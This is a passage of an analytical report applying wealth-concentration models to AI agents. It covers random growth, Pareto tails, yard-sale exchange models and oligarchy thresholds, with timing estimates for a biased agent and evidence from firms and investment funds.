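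Sornette and Cont show that in a growing economy, the tail is stable only if the inflow b grows faster than the average log growth rate of reinvested holdings. If agents' budgets typically grow by 0.05 per cycle in log terms, base budgets would have to grow by 0.0575 to keep α at 1.5. If a company fixed its base budgets in the first week and let agents reinvest their earnings, b would soon be negligible, and the spread would widen much as it does under pure Gibrat growth.

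A minimum budget, or floor, has a similar effect. If average holdings are fixed, Gabaix's formula is α = 1/(1 − floor/average), so a floor of a third of the average gives 1.5, and a floor of a sixth gives 1.2. He adds that small populations behave differently and reports a corrected formula by the physicist Ofer Malcai and colleagues. For 1,000 agents, the corrected formula gives an α of 1 when the floor is about 11% of the average and below 1 when the floor is lower, and a few agents can then hold a large share of the total.

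If all agents start with equal holdings, the tail also takes time to form. Sornette and Cont estimate that after t cycles it extends only to about e^(σ√t) times the typical holding, or about seven times after 400 cycles in the example. Holdings above that level are rarer than the power law implies.

### Where the model fits badly

The formula for α assumes that volatility is the same at every size. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud, 2024) reports that volatility among US listed firms falls roughly as size to the power −0.2. Large firms are therefore steadier than small ones, but less steady than they would be if firms consisted of equal and independent units, which would give a power of −0.5. The paper finds that the leading models of firms as collections of units do not fully explain this pattern.

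Even this slow decline would thin the tail considerably. Gabaix gives a formula for the local exponent when growth and volatility vary with size:

α(w) = 1 − 2g/v² + d ln v²/d ln w,

where g is average growth relative to the benchmark and v is the volatility at size w. Suppose that v is 0.1 at some reference size and falls as w^(−0.2), while g stays at −0.25% per cycle, its value in the α = 1.5 case. The local exponent is then about 1.1 at the reference size, 1.9 at ten times that size and 3.8 at a hundred times. Very large holders would be far rarer than the table implies.

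An agent that earns its money from thousands of small, independent jobs might become steadier in this way as it grows, but one that puts its whole budget into a single trading strategy would not. Diversification reduces luck but not bias, so a large agent whose δ exceeds m still increases its lead, with fewer setbacks.

The model also assumes that each cycle's luck is independent of the last. Beare and Toda tested this assumption on the populations of Japanese municipalities from 1970 to 2010. With independent growth shocks, the fitted model implied an α of 8 to 9, but the observed value was about 1.3. When they allowed good and bad spells to persist, the model came close to the data. Persistence could be just as important for agents, since an agent that finds a profitable niche may keep it for many cycles. If the correlation between one cycle's luck and the next were 0.5, and halved with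 each further cycle, the long-run variance would triple and α in the example would drop from 1.5 to 0.5.

### Why a Pareto tail does not prove compounding

Many processes without reinvestment also produce Pareto tails. *A Master Equation for Power Laws* (2022) describes several, including taking the inverse of another quantity. For example, if agents earn in proportion to their speed, and the time they need for a job is spread evenly between zero and an hour, their earnings have a Pareto tail with α = 1. Matching can also produce a Pareto tail. In a model Gabaix describes, the most talented chief executives run the largest firms, and their pay has a Pareto tail partly because firm sizes do. Agents that differ only slightly in quality could also end up with very unequal incomes if the best served the largest clients.

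Compounding can also produce a Pareto tail when returns don't vary. Beare and Toda cite a 1957 result in which all holdings grow at the same constant rate and holders exit at random. The richest holders are then the oldest, and α equals the exit rate divided by the growth rate. An α of 1.5 could therefore reflect volatile returns or differences in age alone.

It is often hard to establish that a tail is Pareto. Sornette and Cont show that a lognormal can look like a power law whose exponent changes slowly with size. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) warns that fitting a straight line to a log-log plot can give badly wrong exponents, and that researchers can rarely be certain that a quantity follows a power law.

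Research on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, illustrates these difficulties, although it concerns attention and activity rather than money. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a power-law pattern in follower counts and a correlation of 0.43 between followers and karma, a reputation score. It concludes that agents preferentially attach to those with good records. But the correlation would also arise if good posts earned both followers and karma and neither affected the other.

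Other analyses of the site differ on the shape of the tail. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, find that comments per post fit a power law during the launch phase, but that a lognormal, or a power law with a cutoff, fits better over the first eight months. The arrival of new agents fell by more than a factor of 100 over the same period. This fall may not explain the change in fit, even though new entry can sustain a Pareto tail, because the distribution is over posts and agents were still adding about 10,000 posts a day. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) fits a lognormal to activity per agent. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) notes that two earlier studies, one of which reported a heavy tail in participation, did not separate automated token minting from conversation. That heavy tail could therefore come partly from mixing two kinds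 of activity.

*Let There Be Claws* (2026) finds that early accounts gained the most attention in Moltbook's first 12 days, but the cause is unclear. The paper suggests that agents may have learned from their training data to defer to popular accounts, or that the site's vote counts and trending feeds may direct more attention to accounts that already have it.

*Powerlaw* (2013), which describes software for fitting these distributions, recommends an experiment when statistical fits cannot distinguish between mechanisms. An operator could give randomly chosen agents 10% more starting budget than the others and track their lead. Under Gibrat's law, they would stay about 10% ahead on average. Their percentage lead would shrink if every agent earned the same fixed wage, and it would grow if larger budgets earned higher rates of return.

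## Exchange models in which one holder ends with everything

Random-growth models assume that each holder's luck is independent of everyone else's. But when agents trade or bet with one another, one agent's gain is often another's loss. Physicists and economists study this case with asset-exchange models, in which a fixed population exchanges a fixed amount of wealth through random deals between pairs. Whether the wealth stays spread out or ends up with one agent depends largely on how much the two sides stake.

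The best-known example is the yard-sale model, which Anirban Chakraborti proposed in 2002. At each step, two randomly chosen agents bet a fixed fraction, f, of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin flip. The flip represents pricing mistakes. If two agents swap items of equal value, neither becomes richer, but if one overpays, the other gains the difference.

### Why fair bets favour the richer agent

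Suppose agent A has 190, agent B has 10, and f is 20%, so the first stake is 2. If B wins, it has 12 and the next stake is 2.4. If B loses, it has 8 and the next stake is 1.6. Two rounds have four equally likely results.

| B's results | B after one round | B after two rounds | A after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, win | 12 | 14.4 | 185.6 |
| Win, loss | 12 | 9.6 | 190.4 |
| Loss, win | 8 | 9.6 | 190.4 |
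| Loss, loss | 8 | 6.4 | 193.6 |

B's average result is 10, so the game is fair, but B is worse off in three cases out of four. A win multiplies its wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so one win and one loss leave it with 96% of what it had. If B wins and loses equally often over 100 rounds and never overtakes A, it ends up with 1.3. Its average stays at 10 only because it has a small chance of winning most of the money. A stakes only about 1% of its wealth each time and can survive a long losing streak.

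An equal start does not prevent this. If both agents begin with 100 and A wins the first round, they have 120 and 80, and the next stake is 16. If B wins that round, A is still ahead, 104 to 96.

Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, give a short proof that one agent's share is certain to approach 100%. Each agent's chance of being that agent equals its starting share, so each of 1,000 equal agents has a 0.1% chance. The proof uses the Herfindahl index. If the stake is a fraction ω of all wealth, a fair deal raises the index by 2ω² on average. In the equal-start example, ω is 0.1 and the index rises from 0.50 to 0.52. Since the index can't exceed 1, stakes must eventually shrink towards zero, which is possible only if no two agents both keep a substantial amount. *Wealth concentration in systems with unbiased binary exchanges* (2020) reaches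 the same conclusion for every exchange model in which neither side gains on average, if the population is very large.

Börgers and Greengard show that each agent's chance of ending up with everything equals its starting share, even if agents differ in the fraction they are willing to stake. Winning slightly more often raises that chance a great deal. If two agents start equal, f is 10% and one of them wins 51% of rounds, its chance of ending up with everything is about 70%. If it wins more than about 52.5% of rounds, it is certain to end up with everything, because its wealth then tends to grow even while it is the poorer agent. These odds come from a small-stakes approximation, not a published study. With f at 10%, the poorer agent's volatility is about 0.1 and a δ of 0.01 corresponds to winning 55% of rounds, so the standard biased agent would eventually own everything. A 1% advantage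 hardly mattered in the network model with γ = 2, because the first few links largely decided the winner. It matters more here because it applies in every round and an early loser can recover.

### Rules that keep wealth spread out

The outcome changes if the stake doesn't shrink with the poorer agent's wealth. In the simplest version, a random agent gives one unit of money to another random agent, if it has one to give. An agent that wins once and loses once ends up with what it started with. An agent with nothing can't lose any more but can still receive a unit, so reaching zero doesn't exclude it from later exchanges.

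Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko analysed exchanges of this kind in 2000. They are called kinetic models because money passes between agents much as energy passes between colliding gas molecules. As Greenberg and Gao (2023), in *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, explain, wealth settles to an exponential distribution,

p(w) = (1/T)·exp(−w/T),

where T is average wealth. This happens under any exchange rule that makes each deal as likely as its reverse. Under this distribution the Gini coefficient is 0.5, the top 1% hold about 5.6% of the total, and the richest of 1,000 agents typically holds about 0.75%. The result depends on letting agents with nothing continue. Greenberg and Gao describe an otherwise similar model that removes them, and one agent ends up with everything. An operator that shuts down any agent whose balance reaches zero would be applying the second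 rule.

Wealth also stays spread out if the stake is a fraction of the loser's wealth. If A holds 190, its opponent holds 10 and the fraction is 20%, A risks 38 to win 2. *Wealth Distributions in Asset Exchange Models* (2010) explains that rich agents lose much more in a bad deal than they gain in a good one, which leads to a steady state. But according to *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* (2014), the writer Brian Hayes named this rule "theft and fraud" because no agent would willingly trade with a poorer one.

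Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Marc Mézard combined trade with random investment returns in 2000. In their model, an agent's wealth changes according to

dw_i/dt = η_i·w_i + Σ_j (J_ij·w_j − J_ji·w_i),

where η_i is the agent's random rate of return and J_ij is the rate at which agent j spends its wealth on what agent i sells. Random returns drive holdings apart, while trade brings them together, because rich agents spend more than poor ones. If every agent spends a fraction J of its wealth per cycle, spread evenly over the others, the distribution has a Pareto tail with α = 1 + 2J/σ², where σ is the volatility of returns. This is the steady-income formula again, with sales to other agents supplying the income. Greenberg and Gao caution that in a finite population the formula holds only for a limited time.

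In a variant of the kinetic model that Greenberg and Gao review, each agent holds back its own fixed fraction of its money, and the two sides of an exchange pool the rest and divide it at random. Agents that hold back nearly everything become the richest, because they contribute little to each pool and can win much of what others contribute. This is true even if the rules favour the poorer side. In a yard-sale model that protects the poorer side, however, agents that save an intermediate fraction do best. Whether a habit counts as an acquisitive bias therefore depends on the market's rules as well as on the agent.

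### When wealth itself improves the odds

Richer people often get cheaper loans and better returns. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, add such a benefit to the yard-sale model and call it wealth-attained advantage. They bias the coin towards the richer agent in proportion to the difference in wealth, with coefficient ζ. They also collect a fraction τ of everyone's wealth per unit of time and return it in equal shares.

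If ζ is no greater than τ, no agent keeps a significant share in a very large population. If ζ is greater, a vanishingly small fraction of agents, which they call the oligarchy, holds a lasting share. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, show that this share, c, follows

c' = c[ζ(1−c) − τ].

The coin's bias toward the oligarchy grows with the oligarchy's lead, and so with its share of wealth, c. The amount the oligarchy can win depends on the share others still hold, 1−c. It therefore gains ζc(1−c) per unit of time. It pays τc in tax, and its equal share of the refund is negligible. If ζ exceeds τ, gains and payments balance at c = 1 − τ/ζ. Otherwise, c falls to zero.

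For example, with ζ = 0.03 and τ = 0.02, the final share is one third of all wealth. A holder that starts with 0.1% needs about 580 time units to reach one sixth, which is half the final share. The table, calculated from the equation, shows the effect of other values of τ.

| τ, with ζ = 0.03 | Final share | Time from 0.1% to half the final share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 230 |
| 0.01 | 67% | 330 |
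| 0.02 | 33% | 580 |
| 0.025 | 17% | 1,020 |
| 0.029 | 3% | 3,480 |
| 0.03 or more | 0 | never |

The final share falls smoothly to zero as τ approaches ζ. In simulations with 64 to 512 agents, Boghosian and colleagues found that the richest agent's share was close to the predicted value, although the threshold was less sharp in small populations.

A fixed bias produces an abrupt change instead. Cristian Moukarzel and colleagues studied this case in 2007, giving the poorer agent the same probability p of winning however large the gap. Greenberg and Gao give the value of p above which wealth stays spread out:

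p* = ln[1/(1−f)] / ln[(1+f)/(1−f)].

One agent ends up with everything if the poorer side's chance of winning each deal is below a threshold, p*. This threshold is 52.5% for stakes of 10%, 55% for stakes of 20% and 63% for stakes of 50%, so one agent can still end up with everything when the coin favours the poorer side in every deal.

With a fixed bias, the poorer agent's average log growth is the same whether it has half of its rival's wealth or a millionth. If that growth is negative, the agent keeps getting poorer, and if it is positive, the agent recovers, so there is no intermediate outcome. With the smooth bias, by contrast, the leader's net growth rate, ζ(1−c) − τ, falls as its share rises, and growth stops when the rate reaches zero. Just above the threshold, this happens while the leader's share is still small.

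Even a tiny τ prevents one agent from owning everything, because everyone receives a refund, but inequality can remain high. A formula that Boghosian and colleagues fitted to their results gives the Gini coefficient when ζ is zero. If σ is 0.1 for the poorer side, collecting 0.01% of wealth per cycle gives a Gini of about 0.87, and collecting 0.1% gives about 0.62.

ζ helps whoever is ahead, while δ belongs to a particular agent. Without luck, however, the standard biased agent's share follows almost the same equation, with δ in place of ζ. Among 1,000 agents, with δ = 0.01, the biased agent ends up with about 50% of all wealth if τ is 0.005 per cycle, but only about 0.2% if τ is 0.02.

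### How well the models fit real wealth

About 11% of American households owe more than they own, which the yard-sale model does not allow. Li, Boghosian and Li (2016), in *The Affine Wealth Model*, permit debt by adding a fixed amount to both agents' wealth before each deal and subtracting it afterwards. They fitted this three-parameter model to ten surveys of American households from 1989 to 2016, adding the Forbes 400 list because the surveys leave those people out. The average distance between the model's Lorenz curves and those from the data was less than 0.0016, on a plot with sides of length 1. In every survey year the best fit was above the threshold, with an oligarchy holding between 22% and 32% of all wealth.

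The close fit is weaker evidence for an oligarchy than it seems. For 2013, the model without debt put the oligarchy's share at 8%, while the model with debt put it at about 30%. The fit also barely distinguishes between one person holding 30% of the country's wealth and the richest 0.1% of households holding it between them, because of how Li and colleagues measure errors. Where the model's curve rises vertically at the right-hand edge of the square, they use the horizontal distance to that edge, which is at most 0.001 for the richest 0.1%.

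Polk and Boghosian (2020), in *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality*, fitted the model to 14 European countries, with average errors of 0.15% to 0.48%. All 14 were close to the threshold, and all but the Netherlands were above it. For many countries, most of the error was among the richest households, the group that matters most here. The fitted redistribution rate was 0.156 in Austria and 1.978 in neighbouring Slovenia, a difference too large to take literally. A likely reason, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that more redistribution and less wealth-attained advantage have similar effects on the curve, so they are hard to tell apart in the data. Both studies assume that wealth has had time to settle to its long-run distribution.

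A good fit also does not establish that exchange caused the inequality. Li and colleagues found that a yard-sale model with redistribution fitted the 2013 data much better than a model of independent random growth when each had one adjustable parameter. But *A Study of UK Household Wealth through Empirical Analysis* (2021) assumes that exchange between households is unimportant, and accounts for the main features of British wealth by letting the rate of return depend on how much a household has.

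### Which assumptions could hold for trading agents

The yard-sale model has no production. *Mean-field theory of an asset exchange model with economic growth* (2021) adds production by creating new wealth at each step and dividing it among agents in proportion to their wealth raised to a power λ. If λ is below 1, no agent ends up with everything, and rich and poor agents can change places. If λ is 1 or more, growth does not prevent one agent from ending up with everything. Production therefore prevents this outcome only if poorer agents receive a larger share of new wealth than they hold of existing wealth. AI agents that outside customers pay by the job might meet this condition. Those that bet against one another, or compete for a fixed quota of compute, produce nothing that could offset their losses.

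Wealth can also concentrate when agents are not paired at random. Greenberg and Gao report that when agents can deal only with their neighbours in a network, p* is the same for every network. Below p*, however, wealth collects with several locally rich agents instead of one. A marketplace in which any agent can deal with any other would remove this protection against one agent ending with everything. The network can also create inequality. In a variant of the Bouchaud–Mézard model in which agents split their spending evenly among their neighbours, an agent's wealth depended almost entirely on how many neighbours it had.

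Agents might also refuse to deal. An agent concerned with long-run growth should turn down a fair bet against a richer rival, since the bet lowers its average log growth. It cannot avoid pricing mistakes so easily, because they come with trades it needs to make. A fair deal raises the Herfindahl index by an average of 2ω², so if all agents valued goods well enough to halve their mistakes, the initial rate of concentration would fall to a quarter. If only some agents valued goods better, they would win more than half of their deals, and concentration could speed up.

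Tying stakes to the poorer side's wealth is realistic where both sides must put up money in advance, as in a betting market, since neither can lose more than it has. It is less realistic for services, because an agent with a budget of 1 can do a job worth 100. If the customer overpays by 5%, the agent's budget grows to 6, whereas a yard-sale deal could at most double it. The model's assumptions are therefore most plausible for agents that trade on their own account, with money put up in advance and no outside income, and much less plausible for agents that mainly sell their work.

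## How long concentration takes

In several of the models so far, one holder eventually has nearly everything. Whether this matters for AI agents depends on how long it takes. For a fixed population without luck, a short calculation gives the time.

### The share equation

Let B be the biased agent's budget and R the combined budget of the 999 others. If the others' budgets grow by g per cycle in log terms, the biased agent's grows by g + δ. The ratio B/R therefore grows at the rate δ, whatever g is. If s is the biased agent's share of the total, B/R equals s/(1−s), which means that the share changes at the rate

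s' = δ·s·(1−s).

Without redistribution, the oligarchy's share in the yard-sale model follows the same equation. The share grows slowly at first because the agent has little to reinvest, and slowly again near the end because little is left to gain.

The logarithm of s/(1−s), known as the logit of s, rises by exactly δ in each cycle. The time needed to go from a share of s₀ to a share of s₁ is therefore

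T = [logit(s₁) − logit(s₀)]/δ.

To go from 0.1% to half of the total, the biased agent has to outgrow each rival by a factor of 999. The natural logarithm of 999 is 6.9, so this takes about 690 cycles if δ is 1% and about 6,900 if δ is 0.1%. Going from half to 99% takes another 460 cycles if δ is 1%.

The starting share matters much less than δ. An agent that starts as one of a million equals, rather than one of a thousand, has a share a thousand times smaller but takes only twice as long to reach half. An agent that starts at 0.1% spends a third of its time to half growing to 1%, and anyone monitoring only large holders would miss this growth.

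The formula assumes that nobody enters or leaves and that δ never changes. If δ started at 1% but halved every 400 cycles, the agent's share would level off at about 24%.

### From cycles to calendar time

It takes about 19 years to complete 6,900 cycles if each lasts a day, or 288 days if each lasts an hour. At δ = 1%, the times are 1.9 years and 29 days.

These conversions assume that the edge per cycle stays the same when cycles get shorter. That might be true if the edge comes from each reinvestment, for example because the agent reinvests slightly more of its proceeds. But an agent that gains 1% a day by taking one more paid job gains only about 0.04% an hour, so it needs 1.9 years to reach half, however often it reinvests.

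A cycle also cannot be shorter than the time it takes to earn money and find a use for it. Customers may pay monthly, and an operator may review compute quotas once a quarter. An agent with an edge of 1% an hour would outgrow every rival by 27% a day, which would require a steady supply of new opportunities.

### Concentration by luck alone

Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion*, calculate when luck alone lets the largest of N independent holders begin to dominate the total. This happens after about

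2·ln N/σ²

cycles, or about 1,400 for 1,000 agents with σ = 0.1. Before then, the many ordinary holders together outweigh the few lucky ones. Afterwards, the luckiest holder's budget is so large that the ordinary ones hardly affect the total. If luck is normally distributed, the largest of the 1,000 agents typically holds about a third of everything at 1,400 cycles, and the top ten hold about four fifths. An agent with δ = 0.1% would need 6,900 cycles to reach half even without luck, so luck would concentrate the resources long before this bias did.

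A larger population delays the change only a little, to about 2,800 cycles for a million agents. Halving σ makes it take four times as long. Only luck that differs between agents contributes to concentration.

*Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth* (Fernholz and Fernholz, 2014) simulates a million households with equal starting wealth and ability but separate risky investments. With a volatility of 0.1 a year, the richest 1% hold about half of all wealth after 500 years and nearly 80% after 1,000. With a volatility of 0.2, the richest 1% hold more than a third within a century.

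Fernholz and Fernholz also prove that the richest household's share, averaged over time, approaches 100%. The proof compares the growth of total wealth with that of a typical household. In log terms, the total grows faster by an average of

(σ²/2)·(1−H)

per cycle, where H is the Herfindahl index. The total can never exceed N times the largest holding, so it cannot outgrow its members forever. The difference must therefore average out to zero in the long run, which requires H to approach 1.

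However, no household keeps the lead permanently. In the simulation with a volatility of 0.2, one household held nearly all the wealth after a little over 1,000 years, but about 500 years later the richest household held less than 20%. The gap in log wealth between any two households is a random walk with no drift, so it always returns to zero eventually. With a lasting bias, the gap would drift steadily upward and eventually stop returning to zero.

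The result holds only without redistribution, which Fernholz and Fernholz define as anything that makes rich households' wealth grow more slowly than poor households' wealth. *A Statistical Model of Inequality* (2016) also finds that a stable distribution requires slower growth at the top. Without that slower growth, a group of rich households gradually separates from the rest, until nobody moves between the two. *A constraint on the dynamics of wealth concentration* (Astuti, 2022) proves a related condition without assuming that the distribution becomes stable. If returns do not tend to fall with wealth, runaway concentration follows unless average additive income, here from labour, grows at least in proportion to average wealth.

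### When the biased agent is the one that gains

Resources can therefore concentrate quickly, but not necessarily on the agent most inclined to acquire them. After t cycles, the bias has added δt to the agent's log budget, while luck has typically moved it up or down by σ√t. The bias's contribution equals one standard deviation of luck after (σ/δ)² cycles. With σ = 0.1, this takes 100 cycles if δ = 0.01 and 10,000 if δ = 0.001.

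Kemp and Bettencourt (2021), in *Statistical Dynamics of Wealth Inequality in Stochastic Models of Growth*, find the same kind of crossover when every holder has its own lasting growth rate. If all start equal, the variance of log holdings after time t is

σ²t + σ_G²t²,

where σ_G is the standard deviation of growth rates across holders. Luck dominates early and lasting differences dominate later. In one of their examples, σ is 15% a year and σ_G is 2.5%, which puts the crossover at 36 years. They also examine populations in which poorer holders start with the higher growth rates. Inequality may fall for a while, but it then rises again as the fast growers overtake the others and pull away.

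A lead of one standard deviation is not enough to beat the luckiest of 999 rivals. The table gives the approximate chance that the biased agent holds the most resources, assuming luck is normally distributed with σ = 0.1. Without a bias, the chance would be 0.1%.

| Cycles | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 0.3% | two in three |
| 10,000 | under 2% | almost certain |
| 100,000 | about even | almost certain |

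Luck also makes the share equation misleading for a single holder. It raises the total by creating a few very large budgets, and a typical holder does not share in that gain. While a biased agent's share is small, the logarithm of its share changes by an average of

δ − (σ²/2)·(1−H)

per cycle. With σ = 0.1 and resources widely spread, the second term is about 0.5% per cycle. At δ = 1%, this cancels half of the edge. After 690 cycles, the agent typically holds about 3.5% of the total instead of half, and it typically needs about 1,250 cycles to reach half. Even then the outcome is very uncertain, since one standard deviation of its own luck would put its share at about 3% or 97%.

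At δ = 0.1%, the edge is smaller than the second term, so the agent's share typically falls at first. After 1,400 cycles, the agent typically holds about 0.001% of the total, which is a hundredth of its starting share but still about four times what a typical rival holds.

The share equation is therefore reliable for a single holder only if δ is much larger than σ²/2. It also works well for a while if many agents share the bias and their luck is independent. If 100 of the 1,000 agents have δ = 1%, their combined share reaches half after about 220 cycles. By Peters and Adamou's formula for the variance of an average, luck would typically move that share by only about seven percentage points in either direction.

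Shorter cycles could also make bias matter more relative to luck. If a day's luck, with σ = 0.1, is the sum of 24 independent hours of luck, σ is about 0.02 per hour. If the agent still had an edge of 0.1% in every hourly cycle, its accumulated edge would equal one standard deviation of accumulated luck after about 17 days, and it would typically hold half of the total after about a year.

### How quickly inequality has risen among people

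The top 1%'s share of income in the United States has risen by at least five percentage points since the 1970s. In *The Dynamics of Inequality*, Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016) asked whether random growth could explain such a fast rise. In their basic model, workers' incomes grow at random, and workers retire after an average of 30 years. The researchers raised the yearly variance of income growth from 0.01 to 0.025, starting in 1973, and tracked how the income distribution moved toward its new long-run shape.

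The model adjusts far too slowly. Half of the adjustment takes about 20 years across the whole distribution, and 40 to about 100 years on measures that give more weight to high incomes. Adding sudden jumps in income makes the top of the distribution adjust even more slowly.

Gabaix and colleagues found two changes that could make inequality at the top rise quickly. In the first, some people's incomes grow much faster than others' for a limited period, six years on average. The model reproduced the American data when this growth advantage increased from 5 to 13 percentage points a year. In the second, income growth rises with income, for example because top managers' skills become more valuable, and inequality at the top can then change immediately. The researchers call their quantitative results suggestive because there are no good estimates of how fast the fast growers' incomes grow, or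 for how long.

An acquisitive bias is a lasting difference in growth, and a rate of return that rises with an agent's budget is the advantage of size described in the second change. If AI agents' holdings became concentrated much faster than their volatility could explain, one of these two causes would be more likely than luck.

The *Online Appendix to “The Dynamics of Inequality”* applies the argument to wealth. With a volatility of 0.3 a year, half of the adjustment takes at least 26 years, which is too slow to match even the more gradual of two estimates of the rise in American wealth inequality. The appendix cites Norwegian and Swedish records in which some people earn persistently higher returns and richer people tend to earn higher returns. But adding fast growers to the model did not make wealth inequality respond quickly when the gap between the return on wealth and economic growth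 widened.

For AI agents whose distribution of resources has settled because they receive a steady income, the same formula gives any adjustment a half-life of at least 5.5/(σ²α²) cycles, where α is the new tail exponent. With σ = 0.1, the fall in α from 1.5 to 1.2 in the earlier Pareto example would have a half-life of at least 385 cycles, which is just over a year if cycles are daily and 16 days if they are hourly.

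### Horizons for one biased agent

The table shows how long one biased agent among 1,000 equals needs to reach half of the total. The figures were calculated for this report from the formulas above. They assume a closed population, no redistribution, and per-cycle values of δ and σ that don't depend on the cycle's length. When luck is included, the time given is when the agent has an even chance of holding at least half.

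| δ per cycle | Luck | Cycles to half | If cycles are daily | If cycles are hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 6,900 | 19 years | 288 days |
| 0.1% | σ = 0.1 | about 100,000 | 280 years | 12 years |
| 0.5% | none | 1,400 | 3.8 years | 58 days |
| 0.5% | σ = 0.1 | about 4,200 | 12 years | 6 months |
| 1% | none | 690 | 1.9 years | 29 days |
| 1% | σ = 0.1 | about 1,250 | 3.4 years | 52 days |
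| 5% | none | 140 | 4.5 months | 6 days |
| 5% | σ = 0.1 | about 150 | 5 months | 6 days |

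## What firms, investors and households show about lasting advantage

The time estimates so far assume that a biased agent keeps the same edge however large its budget becomes. In many activities growth slows with size, because holders take the best opportunities first. A simple rule for this is

dw/dt = r·w^β,

where w is a holder's resources, r is how productively it uses them, and β is the returns-to-scale exponent. If β is 1, a holder grows at the same percentage rate at every size. If β is 0.9, a holder ten times as large grows about 21% more slowly in percentage terms, and if β is 0.5, about 68% more slowly.

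When β is below 1, a more productive holder pulls ahead only up to a point. Its percentage growth falls as it gets larger, until its rivals are growing just as fast. The ratio of the two holders' resources settles at

(r₁/r₂)^(1/(1−β)).

The table applies this formula to two advantages. If ordinary budgets grow by 5% per cycle, a 20% higher r is initially equivalent to the standard δ of 0.01. The last column gives the final share of the agent with the advantage, among 1,000 agents.

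| β | Final ratio, r 1% higher | Final ratio, r 20% higher | Final share, r 20% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.4 | 0.14% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 0.6% |
| 0.95 | 1.2 | 38 | 3.7% |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 83 million | almost 100% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | 100% |

A small difference in β therefore has a large effect. At β = 0.95, the agent with the 20% edge never gets past 3.7% of the total, but at β = 0.99 it still reaches half. Without luck, diminishing returns at β = 0.99 only delay that point from about 690 cycles to about 1,110.

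An edge can also disappear because r₁ falls back towards r₂, for example when rivals copy what the leader does. Data on people and organisations provide evidence about β and about how long an edge lasts, but seldom about both at once.

### Firms

The sizes of American firms look like the result of nearly proportional growth. In *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, Axtell (2001) used 1997 census records to sort about 5.5 million firms with employees into classes, each covering sizes three times as large as the last. He then plotted the number of firms in each class against size on logarithmic scales. The points fell near a line with a slope of −1.008 (standard error 0.040), which implies a Pareto tail with α of about 1. The slope was −1.039 when he measured size by revenue and −0.963 when he added 15.5 million businesses without employees. Data for 1992 gave similar results.

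In the random-growth models, α is close to 1 when almost nothing holds back large holders or lifts small ones, which would suggest a β near 1. Strongly diminishing returns could also produce that distribution. Suppose that β is 0.9 and every firm has reached its final size, which is then proportional to r^10, where r is productivity. If productivity has a Pareto tail with an exponent of 10, firm size has a Pareto tail with an exponent of exactly 1. Only about one firm in a thousand would be more than twice as productive as the least productive firm, but those firms would be more than a thousand times as large. We cannot use size data alone to distinguish this case from one in which firms grow in proportion to their size and differ only in luck.

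Axtell's data also contain fewer very large firms than his line predicts. He counted 54 firms with more than 88,573 employees. With α = 1, about 18 of them should have had more than three times that many employees, and about six should have had more than nine times as many. Only six firms passed the first threshold, and none passed the second. If firms' sizes are independent, a shortfall this large at the first threshold would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand samples. Diminishing returns at very large sizes would explain it, but so would competition law or the limited number of workers in one country.

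Axtell's work also shows how a researcher who sees mainly large, successful holders can easily get the shape of the whole distribution wrong. An earlier study of publicly traded firms had found a lognormal distribution instead of a Pareto one. In Axtell's figures, firms with at least 500 employees make up about 40% of the publicly traded sample but only 0.3% of all firms.

A size distribution also doesn't show whether the same firms stay at the top. Axtell (2006), in *Firm Sizes*, found that fluctuations in the Kesten process are quite different in character from those in real firms' growth. The model can therefore match firm sizes at one point in time and still be wrong about how they change. Gibrat's law makes a more direct prediction about change, that average percentage growth is the same at every size, which amounts to β = 1. Amaral (2001) reports that volatility varies with size in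 national economies as well as in firms, but that finding concerns luck, while β depends on average growth.

Economists who study the persistence of profits follow the same firms over time and estimate how much of an unusually high profit rate remains a year later. The size of a lead depends on this kind of persistence. If a fraction λ of a holder's extra growth survives from each cycle to the next, an initial edge of δ adds up to a total logarithmic lead of δ/(1−λ). With δ = 1% and λ = 0.5, the holder never gets more than about 2% ahead. Growing from 0.1% of the total to half requires a logarithmic lead of 6.9, so an initial edge of 1% per cycle would need a half-life of at least 480 cycles. That is almost five centuries if a cycle is a year, and about 16 months if it is a day.

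A firm can stay profitable because customers prefer its products or because it keeps competitors out, so even very persistent profits would not prove that it is better than its rivals. Both also raise its market share, so the same ambiguity affects arguments about "superstar" firms, highly productive firms that take a growing share of their industries. Studies that follow only surviving firms make advantages seem more durable than they are, because they leave out firms that closed after losing theirs.

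### Investors

Investment funds provide clearer evidence, because researchers can compare each fund's return with that of a passive benchmark of equal risk. Funds that beat the benchmark one year do not predictably beat it the next, yet investors keep moving money into recent winners. Berk and Green (2004) show in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* that both patterns could arise even if managers differ greatly in skill and investors are fully rational. Many researchers had concluded that good results were luck and that the investors were irrational.

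In their model, a manager's skill is the average excess return on the first dollar invested, before costs. Nobody knows it exactly, and everyone learns about it from past returns. Costs rise with the square of the amount actively invested, because a manager with more money has to spread research over more investments and larger trades move prices against the fund. Investors move money into funds with positive expected excess returns and out of funds with negative ones until the expected excess return is zero.

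The fund's size is then

φ²/(4cf),

where φ is investors' estimate of the manager's skill, c sets how quickly costs rise, and f is the fee as a fraction of the fund. Suppose that φ is 6.5% a year and f is 1.5%. The fund grows until the manager actively invests only 46% of it and keeps the rest in the benchmark. Over the whole fund, skill then adds 3% a year before costs. Trading and research costs take half of this, the fee takes the other half, and investors get no more than the benchmark return. A manager who seemed twice as skilled would run a fund four times as large, and investors would still get nothing extra.

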